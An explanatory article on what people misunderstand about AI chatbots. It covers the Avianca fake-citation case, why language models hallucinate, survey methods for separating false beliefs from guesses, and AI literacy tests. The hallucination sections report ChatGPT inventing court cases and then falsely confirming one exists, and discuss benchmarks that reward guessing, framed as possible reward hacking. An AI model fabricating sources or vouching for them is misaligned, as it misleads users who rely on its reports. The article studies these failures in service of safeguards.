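# Measuring What Users Misunderstand About AI, and Aiming Safeguards at It

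## What is a misconception about AI, and what would it mean to target one?

Misconceptions about artificial intelligence (AI) are false beliefs about how AI systems work, how often they err, or what sort of thing they are. One common misconception is that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. People disagree about whether some other beliefs are false, such as the belief that a chatbot has feelings. These beliefs matter for safety because a person who misjudges a system may trust an answer that needed checking or rely on a chatbot in harmful ways. Targeting a misconception means finding out who holds it and designing a lesson, warning, product change or rule to address that specific belief, rather than telling everyone to be careful with AI.

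In early 2023 Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in New York, was writing a brief for a man who said that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. The airline, Avianca, argued that the claim came too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave limited access to federal decisions. He had heard of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and "falsely assumed" that it was "like a super search engine". He asked it for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for such a claim. ChatGPT produced cases with names, citations and quotations, and they went into the brief, but at least six of them did not exist.

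In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) described the reasoning that the lawyer, Schwartz, gave at the hearing. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation. He had looked for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, could not find it, and cited it anyway. When Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find the cases either, his reaction was that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" and that it might be unpublished. A search engine returns only documents that exist, so someone who mistakes ChatGPT for one will assume that a case they can't find is just obscure.

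Judge Castel rejected Schwartz's claim that until May he could not fathom that ChatGPT had invented the cases. He found bad faith and imposed sanctions. It is hard to tell from the outside how much of the harm came from the misconception and how much from avoidance.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that a computer uses to calculate what text is likely to come next. Developers set the weights by training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's completions are close to random. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over millions of sentences, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely endings. Later training, in which people supply example answers and rate the model's replies, changes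 the weights again and produces the helpful manner that users know.

When a user sends a message, the software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool that lets beginners look inside language models, points out that each run uses only the weights and the text in the prompt. It also notes that a chat window hides this process by showing the reply as one finished block, which helps explain why people think the system fetched it.

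A language model's weights hold facts, but not as a set of stored documents. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the weights as a lossy compression of the training text, from which the model occasionally reproduces a famous or much-repeated passage word for word. Lin distinguishes the weights from two other places where a chatbot product can hold information: the context, meaning the conversation and any other text in the current prompt, and external storage such as logs, user profiles and document collections.

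Web search and stored memory are part of the product around the model. When search runs, the product fetches pages and adds their text to the context, which the model then uses to write its reply. Memory works in much the same way. In ChatGPT, it can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, but the system does not search a user's history for every response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Search tools are on by default, according to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, and users can tell whether a reply used them by looking for cited web sources.

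The belief that a chatbot looks things up is now true of some answers and false of others, even within one conversation. The version Schwartz used had no search feature. Someone who holds the belief today will be right more often, which probably makes the exceptions harder to notice.

Looking something up does not guarantee a correct answer either. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI, has a card warning that the model's own answer may differ from the one it finds through a browser. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems with built-in retrieval still made things up 17% to 33% of the time.

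### Why hallucinations occur

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed explanation, which has two parts, one for each stage of training.

The first half is statistical. Suppose someone used a language model as a judge of whether statements are valid, accepting any statement to which the model gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a judge:

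errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in judging − (valid answers ÷ possible wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match reality, and ordinary training keeps it small. Birthdays illustrate the formula. They follow no pattern, and each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model can only guess whether a date is correct, and it will be wrong half the time. The formula doubles that error rate to one, so a model that names a date will almost always name a wrong one. The model does nearly as badly on facts that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has finished only this first stage of training should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions, even if the training text contains no errors.

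A model could still avoid the error by answering "I don't know". The second half of the explanation is that it often doesn't because the tests developers use to tune and compare models reward guessing. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. With a penalty of nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

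This argument is about what training rewards. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that it names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for answering regardless, without separating them by experiment. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that one of its Claude models declines to answer by default, but a signal that responds to familiar names switches this default off. The model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines one about an invented "Michael Batkin". When the researchers switched the signal on artificially, the model consistently said that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

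None of this is visible in the finished text, because an invented citation comes out of the same process as a real one and reads the same way. Asking the chatbot to confirm a citation doesn't verify it either. When Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

### Beliefs, gaps and habits

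Here, a misconception is a specific false belief that a person holds with some confidence. A knowledge gap is something a person does not know and would admit not knowing. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports both in students' answers about what causes hallucinations. Some students wrote that they did not know, while others gave a definite but mistaken explanation, such as that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". The difference matters because people with a misconception, unlike those aware of a gap, see no reason to look anything up.

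Whether a belief about AI is false depends on the product. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) gives the example of a worker who uses one chatbot that can read the company's internal documents but not the internet, and another that can open files on the worker's own computer. Lin's definition allows for such differences because it treats a claim as a misconception when it blurs distinctions, such as the one between a model and the product around it, and so invites a wrong inference about the system in question.

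Overreliance and underreliance are behaviours. Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its output when it is right. Either can happen through haste or habit, without a false belief, and a person with a false belief may still check the answer. Emotional dependence is a pattern of use in which a person turns to a chatbot for emotional needs, finds the use hard to control, and lets it crowd out other parts of life. A person can be dependent in this way while knowing that the chatbot is software, and a person who believes it has feelings may use it only occasionally.

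### From a measured belief to less harm

Since beliefs, behaviour and harm can come apart, a safeguard aimed at a misconception has to get through four steps:

1. Measure the belief: who holds it, and how firmly.
2. Show that the belief leads to harm.
3. Change the belief, or make it harmless.
4. Check that the harm fell.

A question can measure something other than belief. A person with no view may tick the "database" option because ticking a box is easy. Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of belief. Someone who asks a chatbot to open a web page may believe that it can, or may just be trying it. The study of programming assistants searched conversation logs for signs of misconceptions, and it describes its findings as inferences from the wording of prompts. People's later explanations of their own behaviour are even weaker evidence, especially when they face a penalty.

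A belief can also accompany a harm without causing it. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed Schwartz's brief, read it only for style and trusted a lawyer he had worked beside for more than 25 years. A lesson on how ChatGPT works would not have stopped him from signing. The harm may also come from a different, related belief. The lawyer Stephen Aarons gave ChatGPT a transcript and other material from a murder trial, expecting "a bulletproof summary", and then filed an appeal brief containing testimony from invented witnesses. New Mexico's highest court fined him $5,000 in September 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Aarons had supplied the source material, so telling him that ChatGPT is not a database would not have corrected his mistake, which was about how often it errs.

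The third step has five kinds of tools: teaching, warnings, product design, model behaviour and law. Teaching and warnings address the belief itself. The jigsaw card is headed "ChatGPT is not a database", and OpenAI's help page includes the line "Confidence isn't reliability". Both give everyone the same message, but a teacher or a website could also assess each person and choose a message to fit, which health researchers call tailoring. Product design can show the sources beside an answer so that users can check it with one click. Developers can change model behaviour, such as by training a model to decline to answer when it lacks the fact. Law can require users to check. A 2026 change to one US state's court rules, which the UNC librarians describe, requires those who file court papers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist. A lawyer under that rule may still believe that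 ChatGPT is a search engine, but the belief will do much less damage. Lin observes that some court orders after the Avianca case regulated "AI use" in general and so missed the specific risk of fabricated sources.

Teaching people that AI is autocomplete rather than a database may lead them to rely on it too little instead of too much. Lin counts "just autocomplete" as a misconception too, because it leads people to dismiss what these systems can do. Some of them, paired with a program that checks their output, have found new mathematical constructions. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, a representation of the final word is already active before the second line begins, which is not what most people picture when they hear "predicts the next word".

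Correcting a misconception may also leave a user's habits unchanged. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still filed quotations that did not exist, even though the firm had trained more than 200 employees. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

Checking whether harm fell requires a count of the harm and some idea of how many people were exposed to it. The programmer Willison (2025) had hoped that the fame of the Avianca case would "inoculate" lawyers, but in May 2025 found 116 cases in a public list of court decisions involving hallucinated material. The legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026) reports that the list had 2,184 by October 2026. Publicity may have failed as a safeguard, but the list, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, does not track the wider use of AI in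 court filings. The number could have risen because more lawyers use chatbots, or because judges and opponents now know what to look for, even if the average user grew more careful. A count of caught errors also leaves out underreliance, since courts would not record the good research that lawyers might throw away along with the bad.

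## How can a survey tell a false belief from a guess?

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the research firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports from the published data that 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 28% chose the correct answer, guessing the next words from learned patterns. Of the rest, 21% chose following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a human in the background writes each reply.

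Nearly half of American adults appear to hold a belief close to the one that misled Schwartz, though some respondents may have been guessing. In the sample, 42% had never used a chatbot, and a person with no idea how one works can still pick an option. Researchers who run quizzes on science, health and politics have struggled for decades to tell false beliefs from guesses.

### Instruments built before AI

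The simplest instrument is the true-or-false science quiz. US interviewers have read out statements such as "Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria" since the 1980s. The National Science Board's *Correct answers to factual knowledge questions in physical and biological sciences* (2018) reports that 25% of Americans correctly called that statement false in 1988 and 51% did in 2016. Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), a survey for the European Commission, used the same statement and found that 53% of respondents across the EU answered correctly. These quizzes are quick and can track knowledge over decades. On nine standard questions, Americans averaged 59% correct in 1992 and 62% in 2018, according to the National Science Board's *Correct answers to trend questions about basic scientific facts, by respondent characteristic*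 (2020).

The quizzes are poor at separating misconceptions from knowledge gaps. Random guessing would get half the answers right on average. The US tables also count "don't know" as incorrect, so the 49% who missed the antibiotics question in 2016 include both people who believed the statement and people who said they didn't know.

Health agencies often use knowledge, attitudes and practice surveys, which ask the same people what they know, think and do. Eurobarometer's *Antimicrobial Resistance* (2018) asks "Do antibiotics kill viruses?" and also whether respondents took antibiotics in the past year, how they got them and why. Researchers can therefore check whether people who get the fact wrong also behave differently. Published summaries often leave out this comparison. *New Eurobarometer results show that large numbers of Europeans are still unaware*, from the EU's disease-control agency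 (ECDC), reported that antibiotic use had fallen by 6% since 2009 and that knowledge was gradually rising. These population-wide trends cannot show whether the people who learned the fact were the ones who cut back.

In the French survey in Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025), in *Antibiotic Resistance*, 41% of adults said in 2024 that they had never heard of antibiotic resistance, which is a knowledge gap. More than 25% thought that the patient's body becomes resistant, when it is the bacteria that do. That looks like a misconception, though some of those people may have guessed from the phrase "antibiotic resistance", which doesn't specify what becomes resistant.

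Health literacy tests measure a skill. In the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), a patient reads 66 medical words aloud, from "fat" and "flu" to "osteoporosis", and the tester counts the ones pronounced correctly. In the Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (TOFHLA), patients fill in words missing from passages, for example by choosing whether a doctor has ordered a "stomach", "diabetes", "stitches" or "germs" X-ray. They also answer questions about pill labels and appointment slips. Both tests help find patients who will struggle with written instructions, but neither detects false beliefs, because a patient who pronounces "antibiotics" correctly can still expect them to cure the flu.

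Concept inventories come closer to telling a false belief from a guess. They are multiple-choice tests whose wrong options are mistakes that students are known to make. The best-known is the Force Concept Inventory, which physics teachers have used since the early 1990s. One of its questions is about two metal balls of the same size, one twice as heavy as the other, dropped together from a roof. The right answer is that they land at about the same time. A student who answers that the heavier ball takes half as long has probably applied the wrong theory that speed of fall is proportional to weight. Writing such options requires a lot of earlier research into students' mistakes. Each wrong option in the chatbot question also reflects a possible misconception, but people who are guessing also choose tempting options.

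Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a slower approach, the mental-models method, for communicating about risks. One of their subjects was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The researchers first draw an expert model, a diagram of what affects the risk and how. They then interview a small number of ordinary people, starting with an open request such as "tell me about radon" and asking specific questions only later. These interviews reveal beliefs that the experts would not have thought to list. Some people, for example, believed that radon contaminates a house permanently, as they imagined other radioactive material would. In fact radon decays within days, so ventilation solves the problem. Finally, the researchers give a closed questionnaire to a larger sample to measure how common each belief is. A suitable true-or-false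 item would be "Once radon has got into a house, the house stays contaminated".

### Why a wrong answer is weak evidence

Some respondents will guess on any closed question. On a true-or-false item, about half of those who guess will appear to hold the false belief, and on a four-option item, about three quarters will choose one of the wrong answers.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which leads them to a wrong answer on "Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria" and a right one on "Electrons are smaller than atoms". The 2008 US quiz allowed a check on this, because interviewers worded one fact in two ways for different people. Of those who heard that the father's gene decides a baby's sex, 62% correctly said "true", while 72% of those who heard that the mother's gene decides it correctly said "false". Habitual agreement would have made the true statement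 easier to get right, so it can't be the main explanation for the difference. The share who failed to give the right answer still differed by 10 percentage points between the two wordings, and the samples were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Joke answers are a smaller problem, but they matter for rare beliefs. In a 2013 poll by the American firm Public Policy Polling, 4% of voters said that shape-shifting reptiles control the world. Some of those voters were surely joking or not paying attention. When only a few per cent choose an option, such as the one saying that a human writes the chatbot's replies, it's hard to say whether anyone believes it.

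The answer options can also suggest an answer. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, describes an earlier survey about American government in which about one in ten respondents was very or absolutely certain of a wrong answer. One wrong option named Nancy Pelosi as Senate minority leader. Pelosi was a famous congressional leader, but in the House. Few would say that people who chose her held this false belief before they saw the question.

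### The misinformed and the uninformed

Political scientists had treated wrong answers mostly as a sign of ignorance. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues argued in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (2000) that this confused the uninformed, who lack knowledge, with the misinformed, who hold a false belief. Random errors by the uninformed should roughly cancel out in a large survey, but the misinformed may all be wrong in the same direction, which shifts public opinion as a whole. The misinformed should also be harder to teach.

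To find the misinformed, the researchers added a confidence rating to a quiz about welfare payments in a telephone survey of Illinois residents. About 300 people answered six questions with five options each, and rated their confidence in each answer from "very" to "not at all". Only 3% got more than half of the questions right, yet on every question a majority felt very or fairly confident. On most questions, the people furthest from the truth were the most confident. For example, about 7% of American families were on welfare at the time. Of the people who chose the right figure, 47% were confident, compared with 74% of those who chose 25%. The exception was the question about welfare's share of the federal budget, where people with the right answer were slightly more confident.

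Another group heard the correct facts from the interviewer before giving their views on welfare, and their views were no different from those of people who had heard nothing. A second study, with a few dozen university students, used a blunter correction. The students estimated welfare's share of the budget, said what they thought it should be, and then immediately heard the true figure, which was usually lower than both. Those students supported welfare spending more than students who heard no correction. Kuklinski and colleagues call this result suggestive and doubt that the effect would last.

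The direction of the errors is weaker evidence of misinformation than it seems. *Misinformed?*, a doctoral dissertation from Duke University, used answers from 35,000 respondents in 22 countries to examine how people estimate the sizes of 42 demographic groups. It found that when people are unsure, they pull their estimates towards the middle, so they overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Welfare took about 1% of the federal budget, so people with no idea would have overestimated it too, without any hostile belief about welfare. Surveys that ask the public how often a chatbot makes mistakes will have the same problem if the true rate is very low or very high. The dissertation also found that misperceptions reported in surveys are four times as likely to be uncertain guesses as firm beliefs.

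Guessing doesn't explain why the people in Illinois with the least accurate answers were so sure of them. To explain their confidence, it helps to know whether people who are sure today will still be sure next month.

### Asking the same people again

Graham tested this by asking the same people the same questions twice. One question, which closely resembles the chatbot item, had four options and no "don't know". It was about which of foreign aid, Medicare (health insurance for older people), national defence and Social Security (state pensions) gets the least federal money. The answer is foreign aid, and 28% got it right. People who were right and people who were wrong were almost equally certain, averaging 2.92 and 2.83 on a five-point scale. One to three weeks later, 65% of those who had been right chose the same answer again, but only 49% of those who had been wrong did. Pure guessing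 would produce 25%. Among those who had been wrong, the very certain were no more likely than the unsure to repeat their answer.

Later surveys used two-option questions and a certainty scale from 50% (a coin flip) to 100%. Graham then calculated the probability each person gave in the second interview to their answer from the first. One Republican was 87% certain in 2019 that Barack Obama had never released a birth certificate, reasoning that otherwise there would have been no controversy. A year later, the same person was 75% certain that Obama had released it, which leaves 25% for the original answer.

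On disputed scientific questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, people who had been 100% certain of a wrong answer rated it 77% likely on average when asked again, compared with 93% for those who had been 100% certain of a right answer. People who had first said that the planet was not getting warmer later thought, on average, that warming was more likely than not. The most stable false belief was that the Trump administration had cut the budget of the CDC, the US public health agency. People who had been completely certain of this still rated it 86% likely on average.

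Perhaps some people had learned the truth between interviews, or had first given the answer that favored their party. So Graham also measured beliefs with money, within a single survey. Respondents chose between a lottery ticket that won if their answer was right and one with a known chance of winning. Someone who would choose their own answer over an 8 in 10 chance, but not over a 9 in 10 chance, is between 80% and 90% sure of it. People who had claimed to be certain of a falsehood that suited their party bet as if they were 78% sure. In *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, Carlson and Hill also paid small sums for accuracy, and had people state beliefs as probabilities to separate being wrong from being unsure.

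Graham concludes that most wrong answers are either blind guesses or "miseducated" guesses. A blind guesser has nothing to go on, while a miseducated guesser reasons from something real but misleading and may reach the same wrong answer again without ever being convinced of it. If this is right, a lot of research on correcting misperceptions has really been about telling people something they didn't know. It also leaves open the possibility that firm false beliefs resist correction. Graham notes that the few studies able to test this either found no difference or did not report the test.

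These results come from online panels and from questions about American politics and school science, so they may not carry over fully to chatbots, which many people use every day. A user who has never thought about how a chatbot works may give unstable survey answers, but if they conclude "it must be looking this up" each time the matter arises, they will skip the same checks as a firm believer. That user should still be easier to help, because there is less to argue against.

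### What each remedy costs

Adding a "don't know" option is the easiest improvement, and it removes many blind guesses. It removes few miseducated guesses, because the people making them think they have a reason for their answer. It can also distort comparisons between groups. Graham cites research showing that women choose "don't know" more often than men and are more aware of what they don't know. A survey might therefore find fewer misconceptions among women partly because men are more willing to guess.

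Confidence ratings add one question per item, but they are worth including, mainly because people who say they are guessing usually are. High ratings are less reliable. In Graham's data, wrong answers reflected even a modest degree of real belief only when people claimed about 90% certainty or more, and a claim of 100% did not guarantee a firm belief.

People may also use the certainty scale differently, so Graham tried training them. Respondents read four short stories about someone answering a question on the price of petrol, judged how certain that person should be, and then saw the best answer with an explanation. The training took a median of 78 seconds in one survey and 63 in the other. It raised the correlation between the two interviews' measures of false beliefs by nearly 40%, from 0.15 to 0.21, which is still low.

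Open questions offer no options, so respondents can't pick out an answer they couldn't have produced themselves. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans for the first type of AI that comes to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and 3% named search engines. Coding answers of a few words is manageable in a national survey, but such short answers give little detail. The 3% may have meant search engines with AI features, or may have thought that a chatbot is a search engine.

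Open questions tell researchers more, but someone has to read and score the answers. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 70 recruiters and job seekers understood a dashboard that measures bias in job recommendations. Six of the nine questions were open, and the multiple-choice ones had at least four options plus "I don't know". Two researchers separately scored a tenth of the answers to check that they agreed, and one then scored the rest. The scoring was worth the effort, because participants' ratings of their own understanding followed how familiar they already were with the subject and did not match their scores. With 2,301 people, the same six questions would produce nearly 14,000 answers to score.

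Repeat interviews test most directly whether a belief is firm, but they require a second survey, and some people will drop out before it. The right answer can also change between interviews. Graham left four economic questions out of one follow-up because the pandemic had changed the facts. Chatbots change quickly too, and a person whose chatbot gained web search between interviews would have a good reason to switch towards "looking it up". Holding the interviews only a few weeks apart limits this problem.

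For a question like the chatbot item, the best value probably comes from offering a "don't know" option, asking everyone how confident they are, and interviewing a few hundred people a second time. Open interviews are better done before the survey, so that the answer options match what people think.

### How many people think a chatbot is a database?

The chatbot question seems to have lacked such checks, since the published shares include no "don't know" and add up to 100%. We can still work out how much guessing could have affected the result if we make an assumption about how people guess.

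Suppose that everyone either holds one of the four beliefs or guesses, and that guessers spread evenly over the four options. Only 6% chose the least popular option, a human writing the replies, so guessers make up at most 6% of the sample on each option, or 24% in total. Since 45% chose the database, at least 39% held that belief. Sampling error could move this figure by about four points either way. If some of the 6% were joking, fewer people guessed, and the minimum rises.

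The weak point is the assumption that guessers spread evenly across the options. Someone who knows nothing about chatbots can still see that nobody is typing millions of replies a day, so a guesser will probably avoid the human writer option. If so, the small share who chose it shows very little about how many people guessed. Guessers may also favor the database, because databases are familiar and "looking up the exact answer" sounds more like what a computer does than "guessing" does. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

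| How guessers choose | Most people who could have guessed | Fewest who held the database belief |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all four options | 24% | 39% |
| Evenly over three, never the human writer | 63% | 24% |
| Half choose the database, a quarter each the next-words and script options | 84% | 3% |
| In the same proportions as the published answers | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, the script option got 21%, so at most 3 × 21 = 63% of respondents guessed, which leaves 45 − 21 = 24% who held the database belief. The last row is extreme and implausible, but the percentages alone can't rule it out. Uneven guessing can also mean that more people held the belief. If guessers never picked the database option, the full 45% held it.

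Graham's foreign aid question allows a rough estimate of how many people would consistently give the wrong answer about chatbots. Suppose some people always repeat their answer and the rest pick one of the four options at random each time. Since 49% of wrong answers to Graham's question came up again, about 31% of the people who gave them must always repeat their answer, because 31% plus a quarter of the remaining 69% is about 49%. If the chatbot question behaved the same way, about 31% of the 45% who said a chatbot looks up its answers, or roughly 14% of American adults, would say so consistently. This estimate relies on a question about a different subject, and it would be too high if people who guess lean towards one option, because they would often pick it twice by chance. Asking a few hundred of the original respondents again would measure the share directly.

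## Which instruments measure what people understand about AI?

The chatbot question is meant to measure one belief with one item. Most researchers who study people's understanding of AI measure AI literacy, a broader concept that usually covers knowing what AI is, using it, judging its output and thinking about its ethics. Some use self-report scales, on which people rate their own abilities, and others use objective tests, which have right and wrong answers. A few researchers read people's conversations with chatbots and look for requests that only make sense if the user is mistaken about the system.

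A safeguard aimed at a misconception needs an instrument that identifies the people who hold it. The instrument must also have criterion validity, meaning that its scores predict the behaviour or outcome that matters, such as whether people check a chatbot's answers.

### Rating your own understanding

An earlier review, which *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) updates, found 16 AI literacy scales published by mid-2024, 13 of them self-report. One is the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS). In its short version, presented in *Meta-Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale* (Koch and Carolus, 2024), people rate ten statements from 0 (they hardly have the ability) to 10 (they have it almost perfectly). The statements include "I can design new AI applications" and "I can prevent an AI from influencing me in my decisions".

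In this version, the "Understand AI" score comes from a single statement about being able to assess the advantages and disadvantages of using AI, so a lawyer who thinks ChatGPT is a search engine could honestly give themselves a 9.

The Scale for the Assessment of Non-experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL) covers technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53 experts reviewed the content of the 31-item scale. Expert review can ensure that the items cover the right subjects, but respondents still rate their own ability on each one.

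Scale developers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1 and is higher when people answer the items consistently. Researchers tend to accept values above 0.7. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.77 for the short MAILS. A high alpha doesn't show that people's ratings of themselves are accurate, since people who overrate all their abilities also answer consistently.

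Self-ratings are cheap enough to use for whole countries. Germany's internet users averaged 51 out of 100 points in 2025 on *AI competence*, a self-assessment indicator from the German think tank bidt. It would be safer to read that score as a measure of how competent they feel.

### Questions with right answers

The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) has 20 multiple-choice questions. Its developers validated it with 355 university students, and its alpha is 0.80. It has the best evidence of criterion validity among the knowledge tests here. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *GLAT*, found that its scores predicted people's performance on tasks with a generative AI system better than their ratings of their own ChatGPT skill did. Only 83 people took part in that comparison, according to Verí, and performing well with a chatbot's help is not quite the same as noticing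 when the chatbot is wrong.

Some GLAT questions depend on vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues point to the ones about tokenization and retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching documents and adding them to a model's prompt. A teacher could know that a chatbot only sometimes searches the web and still miss a question that uses the term "retrieval-augmented generation".

The AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) is longer and aimed at adults in general. Markus and colleagues collected 282 questions from existing tests and online courses, cut them to 107, and gave those to 514 German-speaking adults. They kept 51 questions, which take about 22 minutes and have an alpha of 0.83. People with a computer science background scored nearly half a standard deviation higher than the rest.

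The questions vary a lot, and *Items in the AICOS Long Version* lists them with their answers. One is about what happens when an AI system makes a mistake while learning to recognize a person from labelled pictures. The right answer is that connections in the network become stronger or weaker. The wrong answers include someone deleting the pictures and someone asking the algorithm to remember the picture it got wrong.

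Other questions are now outdated. One is about how to tell whether an online assistant is a person or an AI. The answer scored as correct is to make an ironic remark, because people understand irony better than AI does. Current chatbots handle irony well, so frequent users may find no good option. Markus and colleagues warn that some items could become obsolete and that the scale will need regular revision.

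A 12-question version, AICOS-S, has norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, so a tester can compare one person with the population. The median is 8 right answers. A score of 4 marks roughly the lowest 15% and a score of 11 roughly the highest 15%. AICOS-S has a lower alpha than the full version, at 0.71, as shorter tests usually do.

Klein-Avraham, Ston and colleagues divide knowledge more finely in *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge*. Their 26 questions cover content knowledge (what AI is and where people meet it), procedural knowledge (how AI systems work and how to use them) and epistemic knowledge (what characterizes AI output and how it is produced). The belief that a chatbot retrieves finished answers seems to be a failure of procedural and epistemic knowledge.

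| Test | Questions | Who took it | What higher scores go with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLAT | 20 | 355 university students | Better performance on tasks done with generative AI |
| AICOS | 51 | 514 German-speaking adults | Higher marks on a five-question computing quiz (r = .42) |
| AICOS-S | 12 | 2,131 German-speaking adults | Higher scores on another AI knowledge test (r = .59) |
| Klein-Avraham and colleagues | 26 | 800 internet users in Israel | Lower trust in generative AI, for epistemic and society-related knowledge |

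In the table, r is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two measures have no straight-line relationship. Only the GLAT row involves people using an AI system. The AICOS quiz drew on university exams in computer science and data science, so it shows that people who know about AI also tend to know about computing. Markus and colleagues themselves caution that knowledge often correlates weakly with behaviour.

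Lower trust, in the last row, is an improvement only for people who trusted the chatbot too much.

### Do people know how much they know?

Self-ratings barely track tested knowledge, which is a reason to spend 22 minutes on a test. Verí pooled three studies in which the same people rated themselves and took a test. The correlations were .21 (120 people), .04 (514) and .05 (2,131). The pooled correlation is .055, which means the two measures share about 0.3% of their variation.

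Suppose a training programme had room for half of its applicants and chose those who rated themselves lowest. If self-ratings and test scores both follow a bell curve, about 52% of the people chosen would be in the bottom half on the test, compared with 50% under random selection.

Random error in the two measures can't explain a correlation this low. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the study of 514 people, the corrected correlation is 0.04 ÷ √(0.83 × 0.77), or 0.05.

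The pooled correlation is uncertain. All three studies come from one research programme, used versions of MAILS, and tested German-speaking adults. The 95% confidence interval runs from −.047 to .156, which includes zero, but even at the upper end the measures would share only 2.4% of their variation.

The largest study carries 77% of the weight and contains a discrepancy that Verí could not resolve. Its reported p-value is .11, but a correlation of .05 among 2,131 people should give about .02. A value of .11 would fit a sample of roughly 1,000, so the calculation may have left out some respondents. Without this study, the pooled correlation is .107, with an interval from −.75 to .83, which is too wide to be useful.

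Differences in content may explain part of the gap. MAILS includes statements about using AI to reach one's goals and weighing its consequences for society, while many AICOS questions are about how machine learning works. A person could be good at using AI and weighing its consequences without knowing how machine learning works.

Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, made the comparison fairer by building both measures around the same four themes: concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. In early 2025 they gave them to teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan, 288 of whom completed both. A typical self-rating was "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". A typical test question was about which classroom task suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's choice of words more random. (The answer was brainstorming ideas for new character designs in a game.)

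Correlations between the parts of the self-rating and the parts of the test ranged from .07 to .24. The highest was between self-rated and tested understanding of concepts, so matching the content more closely does seem to help. But a correlation of .24 means the two share about 6% of their variation. If a training programme chose the half of people who rated themselves lowest, only about 58% of them would be in the bottom half on the test.

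One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but did relatively poorly on the test, while another group of 59 rated themselves low despite scoring close to average. When Zhang and colleagues separately analysed teachers with and without earlier AI literacy training, they found overestimation only among those with training, and it was mild. Training may raise confidence faster than knowledge, or confident teachers may be more likely to sign up for it. Because the errors went in both directions, researchers can't turn self-ratings into knowledge scores by lowering them all by the same amount.

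Self-report works better when the statements are about habits. Verí describes the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, 13 items about verifying AI output, wanting to understand it, and reflecting on responsible use. Its developers tested it in six studies with 1,341 people. In a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant, people with higher scores used more varied ways of checking and judged claims more accurately. People may be better at reporting whether they usually check than at judging how much they know. Measuring the habit is probably more useful for predicting harm, but it doesn't reveal what a person who never checks believes.

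### Reading misconceptions from chat logs

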